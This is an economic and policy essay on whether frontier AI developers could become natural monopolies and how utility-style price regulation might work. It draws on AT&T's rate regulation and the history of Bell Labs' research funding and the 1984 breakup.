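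Cloud companies also have stakes in the developers. By 2024 Microsoft had put $11 billion into OpenAI, and Alphabet and Amazon had invested in Anthropic. A company that owns data centres, a model and popular office software could favour its own model, or give a partner better access to chips. Goldstein and Salib reply that no incumbent, including Microsoft, controls these start-ups outright, and that Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel as often as they cooperate.

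Their essay otherwise leaves vertical integration aside, which is its largest omission. They defend this choice by saying that the effects are hard to predict, and they give a good example. When Google began designing its own chips, it became more integrated but also gave Nvidia a serious competitor. Even so, an argument about models alone cannot show that the AI industry as a whole is safe from monopoly.

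Forward Future's *No, Anthropic Won’t Be the Only Company Left* argues that competitors can learn from a model so easily that most of the value goes to suppliers who control a bottleneck, such as chips or computing power, rather than to the model's developer. If so, a regulatory bargain with a model developer would regulate the wrong company. Two of the most important bottlenecks are also outside the United States, where an American regulator would have little power to impose terms.

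### Would utility regulation slow innovation?

Goldstein and Salib argue that even if AI were a natural monopoly, the government should not regulate it like one, at least for now. They rely on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that innovation is greatest when companies face enough competition to keep trying and have enough market power to profit when they succeed. Goldstein and Salib think today's market may be close to that point. About four companies compete at the frontier, and they can briefly earn high profits until followers offer something similar for less.

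Utility regulation would require officials to decide what a good model should do, or to write a specification and ask companies to bid. Goldstein and Salib think this would be a disaster, mainly because nobody can predict how AI will develop. Leading experts disagree about which research will work, so it is better for many companies to make large bets, most of which will fail. They also quote a standard textbook's warning that regulation often outlasts a natural monopoly. For example, railways lost much of their cost advantage once trucks arrived in the 1920s.

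Narechania and Sitaraman worry more about innovation by the businesses that build on AI models. They argue that rules set in advance can protect those businesses, and that waiting gives the largest companies time to entrench themselves. They say that models change quickly but the structure of the supply chain is fairly stable. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) apply a similar argument to application developers, who buy access to models from companies that also sell competing applications. They would ban model providers from unjustly discriminating in price, speed or quality.

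Such a ban would not require the government to choose a monopolist or specify how good a model should be, so the objection that research is unpredictable barely applies to it. The objection applies most strongly to a full copy of the Bell arrangement, in which the government protects one company and a regulator controls price and quality.

The essay's case for innovation is also incomplete as a guide to whether a government should offer AI companies market protection in return for caution. Goldstein and Salib treat rapid progress as the main benefit of competition. They say they are very sympathetic to the concern that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, which is one reason to want slower progress, but they set it aside as a separate question from market power. A government making this bargain would be deciding both questions at once, because it would be deliberately giving up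 some innovation.

### What the market looks like

GPT-4's history shows the risk of extrapolating from a short lead. In September 2023, Vipra and Korinek described GPT-4 as well ahead of other models and OpenAI as having most of the business. By September 2024, 14 companies had models that scored higher than the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard where users compare two answers to the same request. The top five developers were so close that users would have preferred the leader's answer to the fifth-placed model's only 57 percent of the time.

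The OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (June 2026) counts 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent over the same period. The brief also finds that the number of developers offering the best performance available at a given price rose from two to eight in three years, and that a model usually remained the best at its price for only a few months.

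Not all eight developers at that frontier make the most capable models, since a company can get there by selling a modest model very cheaply. For the most capable models, Goldstein and Salib count only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI, and say that each of the four has had a plausible claim to the world's best model at some point in the past two or three years. Ramzanali and Wheeler call Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the dominant builders. The market for the most capable models therefore looks like an oligopoly with a changing leader.

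Customers also save less than falling prices suggest. The OECD points out that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more text per task than chatbots do, so the cost of a task may rise even while the price per word falls.

Open-weight models seem to be following the leading models closely, and Goldstein and Salib put the usual gap at about six months. This competitive pressure depends on companies choosing to give their models away, and their reasons can change. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta gave its models away partly because it earned its money from advertising, and partly because its first model was too far behind to sell.

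OpenAI's share of revenue appears to have fallen considerably. At the end of 2023, its own products and the Microsoft products built on its models received 69 percent of spending on generative AI, while Google accounted for 7 percent. By March 2026, according to a report in The Information that Goldstein and Salib cite, OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion and Anthropic was narrowing the gap. The two measures differ, so they do not give a precise trend, but a company becoming a natural monopoly would normally be widening its lead.

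*The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't*, published by a law-and-economics think tank on Truth on the Market, concludes that lasting market power has yet to appear. The market for models so far supports this conclusion. The OECD, however, expects the risks to competition to grow. It notes that in 2023 Nvidia had a 90 percent share of graphics processors and the three largest cloud providers had 74 percent of their market. It also cites a forecast that capital spending by the five largest American technology companies will reach $660 billion in 2026.

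### Three routes to dominance

A single developer could still come to dominate through market forces, a legal grant or a lead that compounds because AI speeds up AI research.

Market forces would produce a dominant developer if the cost of staying at the frontier grew faster than revenue, because competitors would drop out or merge until one remained. This is possible, and it could happen quickly if investment fell. It would also be visible in advance, because fewer developers would release frontier models and prices would stop falling.

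A legal grant, such as a scarce licence or a merger exemption, could create a dominant developer even in a market that would otherwise support several. The cost test matters most in this case, because if duplication adds only a few percent to the industry's costs, the government cannot justify the grant by the money it saves. It would need another reason, such as safety, and would have to show that this reason outweighed the loss of competition.

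The compounding lead depends on what Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. A developer with a better model than its rivals can use it to do research faster and build the next model sooner. The gap keeps widening unless further progress becomes too difficult too quickly. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help and its owner ends up with a large monopoly. Goldstein and Salib do not discuss this mechanism, although it is probably the most serious challenge to their prediction that fast followers will always catch up.

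AI that speeds up research widens the leader's advantage only if it speeds up the leader more than the follower. If a follower is six months behind and both companies begin working twice as fast, the follower needs only three months to reach the leader's present position. The leader is most likely to gain more speed than the follower if it keeps its best model to itself. Selling the model earns money but also gives competitors a better research tool. A safety rule that delayed public release while allowing internal use could therefore increase the leader's lead. The OECD raises a related concern that companies selected for early access may gain an edge over their own competitors.

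The Bell analogy works best for a monopoly granted by law. AT&T's position lasted as long as it did largely because officials approved its mergers and controlled entry into the market. AT&T also benefited from market forces, including the cost of duplicate wires and the value of reaching more people on one network. But AI users do not need to be on the same system to reach one another, and a trained model loses its lead in months, while a telephone network could stay in use for decades. AT&T's position also did not come from a technology that accelerated its own improvement.

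The government's bargaining position would depend on how a developer gained its monopoly. If the government protects the developer from competition, it can set conditions first and threaten to withdraw the protection later. A developer that wins through market forces already has its monopoly, so the government would have to rely on ordinary regulation, antitrust law or the threat of a breakup. If a developer's lead were compounding, officials would need to agree terms early, while the developer still wanted something from them.

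## Price regulation

When a government grants one company a monopoly, somebody has to decide what the company may charge. American telephone regulators used rate-of-return regulation, which let a company recover its allowed costs and earn a set percentage on the capital it had invested.

### From costs to a monthly bill

Regulators first worked out how much revenue the company could collect in total:

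Allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

The rate base is the capital, invested mainly in wires, switches and buildings, on which the company may earn a return. Suppose a telephone company has a rate base of $2 billion and may earn 7.5 percent on it, or $150 million a year. It also spends $550 million a year on wages and other operating costs, $100 million on depreciation and $100 million on taxes. It may then collect $900 million a year. If it has five million customers, each pays an average of $15 a month.

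Regulators settle these figures in a rate case. In *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, a study of electricity and gas utilities, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025) describe the usual steps. The company presents its costs for a "test year", and officials decide which of those costs were prudent. Officials also choose the allowed return, which has to cover interest on the company's debt and a profit large enough to keep shareholders invested. Interest is easy to check, but nobody can directly observe the profit shareholders require. Companies and consumer advocates often put different assumptions into the same financial models and reach very different estimates.

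In the example above, a difference of only half a percentage point in the return is worth $10 million a year. The FCC opened an investigation of AT&T's interstate rates in October 1965 and heard 66 witnesses over 71 days. Its interim decision, *American Telephone & Telegraph Co. and the Associated Bell System Companies* (1967), dealt mainly with the rate of return and the division of costs between federal and state regulators. The FCC settled on a return of 7 to 7.5 percent. AT&T later asked for 9.5 percent because its costs of debt and equity had risen, and in November 1972 the FCC allowed 8.5 percent.

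The two sides also fought over what belonged in the rate base. Time reported that Paul Walker, who led the FCC's investigation in the 1930s, complained that the Bell System did not subtract past depreciation. If the company in the example had paid $3 billion for its equipment and recovered $1 billion through depreciation, leaving that $1 billion in the rate base would make customers pay another $75 million a year as a return on money they had already repaid.

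### Local and long-distance costs

The FCC set the rates for interstate and foreign services, which made up about a quarter of the Bell System's business in 1967, and state commissions set the rates for the rest. Both kinds of call used the same telephone, wires and local switch, so regulators had to divide the cost of this equipment between the two.

Regulators divided the cost of telephone lines between interstate and local service using a manual published by the national association of state regulators, which had worked it out informally with the FCC and the telephone companies. Suppose a customer's line costs $100 a year. If $10 of that is assigned to interstate service, local rates have to cover $90; if $25 is assigned, they have to cover $75. The split changes how much local and interstate customers each pay, but not the total cost.

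Interstate revenue, after payments to independent companies, went into a common pool. Each Bell company took out enough to cover its interstate expenses and taxes, and the companies divided the remainder in proportion to their interstate investment. All of them therefore earned the same rate of return on interstate business, and a company that let its interstate expenses rise took more from the pool.

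Regulators could also disagree about how fast equipment wore out. In 1983 the FCC told the states to use its depreciation methods when they set local rates. The states' side warned the Supreme Court in 1986 that local customers would face very substantial rate increases, and the Court ruled for the states.

### The Averch-Johnson effect

Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, showed that rate-of-return regulation can reward a company for using too much capital. They modelled a monopoly that maximises its profit under a limit on its rate of return, and applied the model to the telephone and telegraph industry.

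Suppose investors require a 7 percent return and the regulator allows 8 percent. A telephone company can keep its old cables working with a repair crew that costs $9 million a year, or buy $100 million of new cable that lasts twenty years and needs no crew. The cable costs $12 million in its first year, with $5 million in depreciation and $7 million in payments to investors, so the crew is $3 million cheaper. But the company earns nothing on the crew's wages, because customers only reimburse those. The cable goes into the rate base and earns $8 million, which is $1 million more than investors require. The company chooses the cable, and customers pay $13 million that year instead of $9 million.

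In the general model, r is the cost of capital and s is the allowed return. The company chooses its equipment and staff as if capital cost only

r − λ(s − r) / (1 − λ)

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how tightly the limit on profit binds. Whenever s is higher than r, this is less than the true cost of capital, so the company uses more equipment and fewer workers than the cheapest mix. If s equals r, it gains nothing by adding capital.

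Averch and Johnson also predicted that a regulated company might expand into other regulated markets even at a loss, because the investment there would let it earn more from its monopoly customers. AT&T's own cost study for the year to August 1964 fits this prediction. Ordinary long-distance calls and a related service, which had no competition, earned 10 percent or more. Telpak, a bulk private-line service, earned 0.3 percent, and private-line telegraph earned 1.4 percent. The FCC noticed that the lowest returns tended to come from services with competitors. This evidence is only suggestive, because AT&T had to divide shared costs between services, and a different division would have changed the returns.

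For decades, economists found only weak evidence that regulated companies overinvest in this way. One difficulty was that nearly all the tests measured the return a company actually earned instead of the return its regulator allowed. Rothwell and Eastman explain in *A Note on Allowed and Realized Rates of Return* that this biases the results.

Using allowed returns from four decades of rate cases, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that utilities held 3 to 4 percent more capital when the gap between the allowed return on shareholders' money and the actual cost of that money grew by one percentage point. A later version, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2026), gives 2 to 4 percent. The effect seems real but modest. They estimate that excessive returns cost American consumers about $7 billion a year, mostly because consumers paid too high a return on all the capital, including capital the utilities needed.

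They also found that utilities waited longer to ask for new rates when their existing return was generous, and that allowed returns rose faster after capital became more expensive than they fell after it became cheaper. A regulator who reviews prices only when the company asks will therefore tend to allow it too high a return.

### The prices Western Electric charged

The formula works only if the regulator can trust the costs that go into it, and AT&T's operating companies bought most of their equipment from their sister company, Western Electric. Suppose Western Electric could make a switch for $100, including a fair profit, but charged $120. It would keep the extra $20, and the operating company would add $120 to its rate base. Customers would pay the extra $20 through depreciation, and pay a return on it in the meantime.

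In 1922 the Supreme Court held that the telephone company had to justify buying from a single source. AT&T responded with studies comparing Western Electric's prices with those of other manufacturers. *Rate Base Evaluation and Vertical Integration* (McConnaughey and Irwin, 1979) traces the fifty-year argument that followed. In the 1960s AT&T paid the consulting firm McKinsey for one such study, which found Western Electric's telephones 47 percent cheaper than other manufacturers' and its cable 48 percent cheaper.

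Western Electric's prices may have been lower than its competitors', but that did not prove they were fair. The company had a huge guaranteed market, knew in advance what its customers would order and spent nothing on selling to them, so its prices should have been lower. The studies could not show how much lower. The operating companies also paid for much of Bell Labs' research through a separate fee, so Western Electric, unlike other manufacturers, did not have to recover all its research costs in its prices. Some of the competitors' prices in the studies came from catalogues, and those manufacturers might have charged less for a real order.

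The FCC rejected the comparisons in the 1930s and again in 1963, but it did not remove any equipment costs from the rate base. It included the question in its 1965 investigation, left it open in 1967, and assigned it to the second phase of another case in 1971. In 1977 it ruled the comparisons invalid and ordered AT&T to propose a way for the operating companies to buy equipment independently. Independent buying was closer to competitive bidding, which an early proposal for the Communications Act of 1934 would have let regulators require. AT&T's president, Walter Gifford, had called the idea an invasion of the rights of management.

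Oregon's utility commissioner examined Western Electric's profits instead of its prices, as the state court case *Pacific Northwest Bell Telephone Co. v. Sabin* describes. The commissioner compared those profits with the return allowed to the local Bell company. Western Electric had earned more in every year from 1947 to 1972, and the commissioner treated the difference as an overcharge that had inflated the local company's rate base. This method didn't require finding a comparable manufacturer, but it would also take away profits that Western Electric had earned by being efficient.

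A regulator of AI prices would face the same problem if a cloud company owned part of a developer and rented computing power to it. However, the regulator could compare the developer's price with what cloud companies charge outsiders. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) uses a price index for rented AI chips. The comparison would be imperfect, because a developer that reserves entire data centres for years would not pay the same price as an ordinary customer.

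### Price caps

In the 1980s regulators began to replace rate-of-return regulation with price caps. Britain applied one to British Telecom in 1984, and the FCC applied one to AT&T in 1989, after the breakup. A typical cap changes each year according to the formula:

New cap = old cap × (1 + inflation − X)

The price cap rises by inflation minus X, the productivity improvement the regulator expects. If the old cap is $100, inflation is 4 percent and X is 3 percent, the new cap is $101. A company that cuts its costs by $10 keeps the $10 until the next review. Buying unnecessary equipment or overpaying a sister company no longer raises its revenue.

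The advantage shrinks as the review approaches, because officials usually look at the company's costs and profits when they choose the next X. A company that expects this has less reason to save. Price caps also reward a company for cutting quality, so regulators normally combine them with service standards. An AI developer under a price cap would keep money saved on safety testing as profit, like any other saving.

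### An illustration: data centres and safety researchers

The following figures are invented. Suppose an AI developer's investors require an 8 percent return, its regulator allows 10 percent, and its data centres lose their value evenly over five years. The developer can spend $100 million on a data centre or on a year's pay for safety researchers.

The data centre enters the rate base at $100 million, and its value there falls by $20 million a year. At a 10 percent return, it earns $10 million, $8 million, $6 million, $4 million and $2 million, or $30 million in total. Investors require only $24 million of this, so the developer gains $6 million. The researchers' pay is an operating cost, so customers reimburse the $100 million and the developer gains nothing.

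| Treatment of $100 million | Customers pay | Developer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre in the rate base | $130 million | $6 million |
| Safety pay, reimbursed | $100 million | Nothing |
| Safety pay in the rate base for five years | $130 million | $6 million |
| Safety pay, reimbursed with a 6 percent fee | $106 million | $6 million |

A regulator could remove the bias by putting safety pay in the rate base or by adding a fee, as the last two rows show. It could also lower the allowed return to 8 percent, but only if it knew what return investors required. This would remove the reward for excess computing power without adding one for safety.

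Reimbursement would also be weaker in practice than in the table. The regulator sets prices in advance, so a developer that left safety jobs vacant would keep collecting money for those salaries until the next rate case. Officials could prevent this by holding the safety budget in a separate account and returning unspent money to customers.

Once developers earned a profit on safety spending, they would want to classify more of their work as safety. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but the same team might also make the model more reliable for paying customers. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, found a similar problem in how telephone companies divided costs between regulated and competitive businesses. It called the process "unavoidably subjective", even with cost manuals and annual audits. A fee would also reward developers for hiring researchers,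 whether or not those researchers made the models safer.

The bias might be small, since the measured effect on utilities is only a few percent of their capital. Some computing power also goes to safety tests. But frontier developers already have strong reasons to buy as much computing power as they can, and a regulator should be wary of adding another.

Training runs would raise a harder accounting question: how quickly should customers pay for a model? If a $1 billion model entered the rate base for five years, customers would still be paying for it long after better models had replaced it. If the regulator wrote it off in one year, customers would have to pay the entire $1 billion in that year.

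### What would the regulator price?

A telephone regulator could set a monthly charge for a line or a price for a three-minute call, and the service would be much the same a year later. AI developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word, with separate prices for text the model reads and text it writes. These prices can change abruptly. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna on 26 June 2026 at $6 per million tokens written and cut the price to $1.20 on 30 July.

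A cap on token prices would not cap the cost of a task, because one model may use many more tokens than another to do the same work. A regulator could instead choose a level of capability, such as a test score, and track the lowest price at which anyone offers it. The research group Epoch AI did this on six benchmarks and found prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that prices fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports a more recent Epoch estimate, a factor of 13 a year, for models that score at least 81.25 percent on a difficult science test.

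*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall in prices. Zhu combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one measure of capability and compared it with the list prices of hundreds of models, not just the cheapest. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40 percent a year, with a plausible range of 10 to 59 percent. Prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7 percent a year, because most of the improvement came from new models.

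| Estimate | What stays the same | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier | Score on one of six benchmarks | 89 to 99.9 percent |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on a benchmark | 80 to 90 percent |
| Epoch AI, via Tom's Hardware | Score on one science test | 92 percent |
| Zhu | Capability across 64 benchmarks | About 40 percent |
| Zhu | The model itself | About 7 percent |

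The methods differ, and so do the periods. Zhu's index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026, a period that ended just as OpenAI cut Luna's price.

This disagreement would be very expensive for a regulator setting a price cap. Suppose a capability costs $100 today and there is no inflation. Next year's cap would be about $8 if officials set X from the recent Epoch estimate, or $60 if they used Zhu's. The lower cap could bankrupt a developer whose costs had fallen by only 40 percent, while the higher one could let a monopolist keep most of the savings if costs had fallen thirteenfold.

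Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning before they answered. A price cap that followed the falling price of old capabilities could therefore make the newest models unprofitable to offer.

The cost of completing a task is closer to what customers care about, but the evidence on it is unclear. Zhu could not establish whether it had fallen, mainly because the data on each model's token use came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026. *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, found that the median cost of a fully correct answer had fallen only from 5.2 cents to 3.9 cents between older and recent models. The cost of reaching a given overall score had fallen sharply, but a correct answer to any single question had become more expensive because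 answer length had grown faster than token prices had fallen.

Benchmarks would also become less reliable if prices depended on them, because a developer that could charge more for a higher score would have a reason to train its models on the test. Zhu found signs that six of the benchmarks linking older models to newer ones might have leaked into training data. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but under one method it reduced the estimated price decline from 59 percent a year to 32 percent.

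A regulator could avoid choosing a unit by limiting the developer's total return and letting the developer set individual prices. That would bring back the audits and the bias towards data centres. It would partly avoid Goldstein and Salib's objection that officials cannot specify in advance what a good model should do, but officials would still have to judge which research spending was prudent.

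Rate cases for AI would also have to move much faster than they did for telephones. The FCC took about twenty months to reach its interim decision in 1967. Over twenty months, the price of a fixed level of AI capability would fall about seventyfold at Epoch's recent rate and by more than half at Zhu's.

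## Bell Labs and the claim that monopoly paid for research

Regulators let Bell's operating companies charge customers for research, so a small part of each monthly bill went to Bell Labs. Admirers of the arrangement credit this protected income with the transistor and much of modern electronics. If they are right, a government might protect an AI developer's revenue and expect the developer to fund safety research with it.

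### Who paid for Bell Labs

Most of the research money came from the licence contracts between AT&T and its operating companies. *Western Electric*, an account of the Bell System's manufacturer, traces these contracts to the agreements that let the first local companies use Bell's patents. Each operating company paid AT&T up to 2.5 percent of its annual revenue. AT&T spent about 30 percent of this money on research, and Long Lines also contributed, according to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which examined Bell Labs for Congress in 1985. The fee on a $15 monthly bill would have been at most 38 cents, including about 11 cents for research.

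OTA compared the fee to a tax on telephone calls. The operating companies had little say in how Bell Labs spent it and could not withdraw. State commissions occasionally refused to let a company charge customers for part of the fee, arguing that the research did not benefit the state's telephone users.

Western Electric paid for the design of specific products but not for basic research. N. Bruce Hannay, the Bell Labs vice president for research, explained why in Physics Today's *Bell Labs executives express concern over antitrust suit* (1976). He said that nobody could tell how much of a physics programme belonged in the cost of a particular switch, and that trying to decide could lead to endless problems over what to charge the operating companies.

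The table combines Physics Today's figures for 1975 with OTA's for 1982.

| Source of money | 1975 | 1982 | Main use in 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, largely from licence fees | 34.1 percent | 32 percent | Research and systems engineering |
| Western Electric | 48.8 percent | 54 percent | Design and development of products |
| Operating companies, directly | 9.5 percent | 11 percent | Computer information systems |
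| Government contracts | 7.5 percent | 3 percent | Mostly military work |

Bell Labs' budget was $656.5 million in 1975, not far below that of the National Science Foundation, and about $2 billion by the early 1980s, though prices also rose sharply in between. Its staff grew from almost 16,000 to more than 25,000 by 1982. About 3,300 of them had doctorates that year, according to the 1983 article *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much*.

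Military work fell from 30 percent of Bell Labs' income in 1971 to 2 percent in 1976.

Only about 10 percent of Bell Labs' $2 billion annual budget in the early 1980s went to research, which it defined as work with no specific short-term benefit to the company. Most of that was applied research aimed at particular problems, so basic research cost well under $200 million a year. The rest of the budget went mainly to designing and developing products for the Bell System. Bell Labs was still unusual in doing basic research at all. Of 110 American companies that did research and development in information technology in 1981, only seven did any.

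### What the monopoly is supposed to have done

The usual argument is that AT&T had secure revenue because its customers had nowhere else to go, so its managers could pay for research that might take decades to produce anything. They also expected to be running the same network when the results arrived. And because AT&T owned that network, it could use a researcher's solution to one of the network's problems. On this view, these conditions together produced the transistor, information theory and the Unix operating system, which would otherwise have come later or not at all.

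Having a telephone network that used the research mattered as much as having the money to fund it. To build a coast-to-coast telephone line, AT&T's engineers needed a device to restore signals that faded over 3,000 miles. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) explains that the solution, the vacuum tube amplifier, took years of fundamental research, done in close cooperation with the people who put the tubes into the network. The Wall Street Journal's *What Legendary R&D Organization Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026) likewise credits Bell Labs' success to both its enormous budget and the endless supply of problems that a growing network created.

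Bell executives used the same argument against a breakup. Western Electric spent more than $400 million on the No. 4 ESS, a large electronic switching system, including $150 million on development. Hannay said that a company with a smaller research commitment could never have managed it. He added that the British Post Office had to bring five companies together for a much smaller system.

The transistor fits the argument well, because a telephone network needs enormous numbers of amplifiers and switches. Information theory fits less well. Claude Shannon's 1948 mathematics of how much information a channel can carry was clearly useful to a telephone company, but developing it took one man's time rather than a large budget. Unix is the hardest of the three to explain by pointing to a user who was waiting for it, since AT&T could not sell computers to the public, including machines that ran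 Unix, until the breakup.

### Other explanations

Telephone customers paid for most of the research, but that does not show that the research required a monopoly. Bell's early history suggests that a monopoly was not enough to produce it. Bell's early patents kept rivals out, yet Reich (2012) argues in *Industrial Research and the Pursuit of Corporate Security* that the telephone business developed ways of thinking in its first 25 years that held back technical progress until AT&T reorganised. Even in the 1920s, when Bell had most of the country's telephones, Bell Labs' commitment to basic research was "hit-or-miss", according to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*.

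Management could explain the difference. Galambos (2011), in *Theodore N. Vail and the Role of Innovation in the Modern Bell System*, credits Vail with changing the company's structure, culture and attitude to innovation. If management was decisive, research should have changed when the managers changed, even while revenue stayed secure. The early record fits this explanation better than a simple link between monopoly and research. But good managers still needed money, and a company facing competition might have given them less.

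Wartime and military funding is another possible explanation for Bell Labs' results. The inventors of the transistor drew on wartime radar research into germanium and silicon, and Shannon worked on secret communications during the war. If military money drove the results, important work should have fallen off when the contracts did. The steep drop in contracts between 1971 and 1976 offers a possible test, although discoveries can take years to show their value. In 1975 AT&T paid for all the physics research at Bell Labs, so military contracts were not directly supporting it.

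Bell Labs may also have succeeded because it hired exceptional people. In 1976 it employed 481 physicists with doctorates, or 2.5 percent of the American total. To separate the effect of hiring from that of the institution, one could check whether researchers who left did equally good work elsewhere. The breakup provided a sample, since nearly half the technical staff of Bellcore, the laboratory the local companies set up in 1984, came from Bell Labs. This comparison would not fully separate the two effects, because job security, good equipment and freedom from grant applications helped Bell Labs hire those people.

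Fear of antitrust action could have encouraged AT&T to maintain a laboratory the public admired. If so, its spending on basic research should have risen when a lawsuit threatened and fallen after a settlement. Yearly figures could show whether it did. AT&T's duty to license its patents probably better explains why Bell Labs' discoveries mattered outside the company than why the lab made them. The National Research Council thinks the most notable benefit of Bell's research was the semiconductor industry, which it attributes to the mandatory licensing of the transistor patent.

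IBM did similar research without a telephone monopoly. In 1982 it spent $2.05 billion on research and development, against AT&T's $2.13 billion, and said that about 10 percent of this went to research. Arno Penzias, a vice president of Bell Labs, said that IBM published about as many papers per dollar of research as Bell Labs did. But IBM was also dominant and highly profitable, so its example shows that research could thrive without regulated monopoly revenue but doesn't show whether it could thrive under intense competition.

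### The answering machine

In 1934 Clarence Hickman, a Bell Labs engineer, developed an answering machine that recorded callers' messages magnetically. It was about six feet tall, but Bell Labs later made a much smaller one. According to Recording History's *AT&T’s Response*, the engineers saw at once that users could erase a magnetic recording and immediately record over it.

AT&T ordered Bell Labs to stop its research on magnetic tape. The work remained almost unknown until the 1990s, when the historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook in the company's archives. Clark also found memoranda explaining the decision, which an essay in Communications of the ACM summarises. AT&T's managers feared that people would use the telephone less if they knew someone could record them. They thought businessmen might worry that a recorded conversation would undo a written contract. They also thought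 many calls were obscene, indecent or ethically doubtful, and one estimate put these at two-thirds of the total.

AT&T declined to sell the machine and "actively discouraged its development and use by others", writes Clark, whom Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years* quotes. Magnetic tape came to America mainly through German technology after the Second World War. The first magnetic answering machines went on sale in the United States in 1953 but became common only in the 1980s.

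The secure revenue that paid for Hickman's work also made it easy for AT&T to give that work up. AT&T already had nearly all the customers it could get, and it judged that the machine put some of their calls at risk. A company without a telephone network would have had no calls to lose and might have made a fortune from the invention.

The Communications of the ACM essay says that AT&T also suppressed or delayed fibre optics, mobile telephones, fax machines and speakerphones. This probably blames AT&T for too much. Bell Labs helped develop fibre-optic communications, and the National Research Council says that for years the FCC resisted setting aside radio frequencies for mobile telephones. Slow adoption could also make engineering sense in a network whose equipment had to last 20 to 40 years. Hickman's machine is stronger evidence, because the managers wrote down their reasons for stopping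 it.

### Patents after the breakup

Even a monopoly that shelves some inventions could be good for innovation overall if its laboratory is productive enough. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) measured the overall effect in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* by counting patents by inventors living in the United States before and after the breakup. They classed a group of technologies as related to telecommunications if the Bell System had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. They compared the 232 groups that qualified with 6,144 groups in the same broader categories where Bell had been less active or absent.

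They then used a method called difference-in-differences, which in its simplest form is:

Effect = (change in Bell's technologies since 1981) − (change in comparison technologies since 1981)

If a booming economy raised patenting everywhere, the subtraction would remove that increase. The method assumes that the two sets of technologies would have followed similar paths without the breakup. Their paths were similar throughout the 1970s and began to diverge after AT&T and the government announced the settlement in 1982.

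From 1982 to 1990, patenting in Bell's technologies was 19 percent higher than the comparison implied, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 31 percent. That was about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6 percent of all patents granted to American inventors. Companies outside the Bell System accounted for the increase, and nearly two-thirds of it came from firms that already had patents. The breakup therefore seems to have given existing companies a reason to patent more, as well as bringing in newcomers.

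Bell's successor companies patented less after the breakup. To estimate how much Bell would have patented without it, Watzinger and Schnitzer built a "synthetic" Bell from IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighting the three so that their combined patenting matched Bell's before 1982. The successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than the synthetic Bell, a reduction of 24 percent, but about 16 more a year that were in the top 10 percent for later citations.

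Watzinger and Schnitzer found that research and development spending at telecommunications companies outside the Bell group rose in 1983 from about 4 to 6 percent of sales. They checked this because new companies might have patented more of their existing ideas without doing more research. New rules for data services and software patents also arrived at about the same time as the breakup, but patenting still increased by 16 percent when the study excluded data and software patents.

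The estimate for Bell itself is less certain. IBM makes up almost half of the synthetic Bell, and the government dropped its antitrust suit against IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement. If this encouraged IBM to patent more, the comparison would exaggerate Bell's decline. The settlement also ended AT&T's duty to license its patents to anyone who asked, which might have changed how many it filed.

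Patent counts are a poor measure of some of Bell Labs' best work, such as information theory, and eight years is a short time to judge basic research. Watzinger and Schnitzer point out that work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990 later won four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, the highest honour in computing. This shows that the breakup did not immediately ruin Bell Labs, though much of the work relied on people and equipment the laboratory already had.

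The results suggest that AT&T's monopoly supported an excellent laboratory but discouraged research at other companies. The second effect appears to have been larger, at least for work that leads to patents.

### Basic research after 1984

The breakup ended the licence fees from the local companies. AT&T kept Bell Labs and replaced the fees with a charge on its remaining businesses. The long-distance company paid roughly half of it. About 4,000 Bell Labs employees went to AT&T's new computer and equipment subsidiary and 3,000 to Bellcore, leaving about 18,000.

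Basic research did not collapse, as some people had feared it would. In 1989 *Fortune* reported that AT&T's research and development budget had grown from about $2 billion to $2.7 billion and that Bell Labs still devoted about 10 percent of its budget to basic research. According to a count cited by the National Research Council, the number of researchers at the former Bell companies rose from 1,200 in 1981 to 1,920 in 1997, then fell to 1,570 in 2001. Those totals show little about what the researchers were working on, and the Council found that the industry's support had shifted from long-term to short-term research.

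AT&T split itself up again at the end of 1995. Most of Bell Labs went to a new equipment manufacturer, Lucent Technologies, while AT&T kept about a quarter of the research staff. Lucent spent about 1 percent of its revenue on research, so its research spending fell as the company shrank. The local companies sold Bellcore, which had to find customers elsewhere and radically changed its research.

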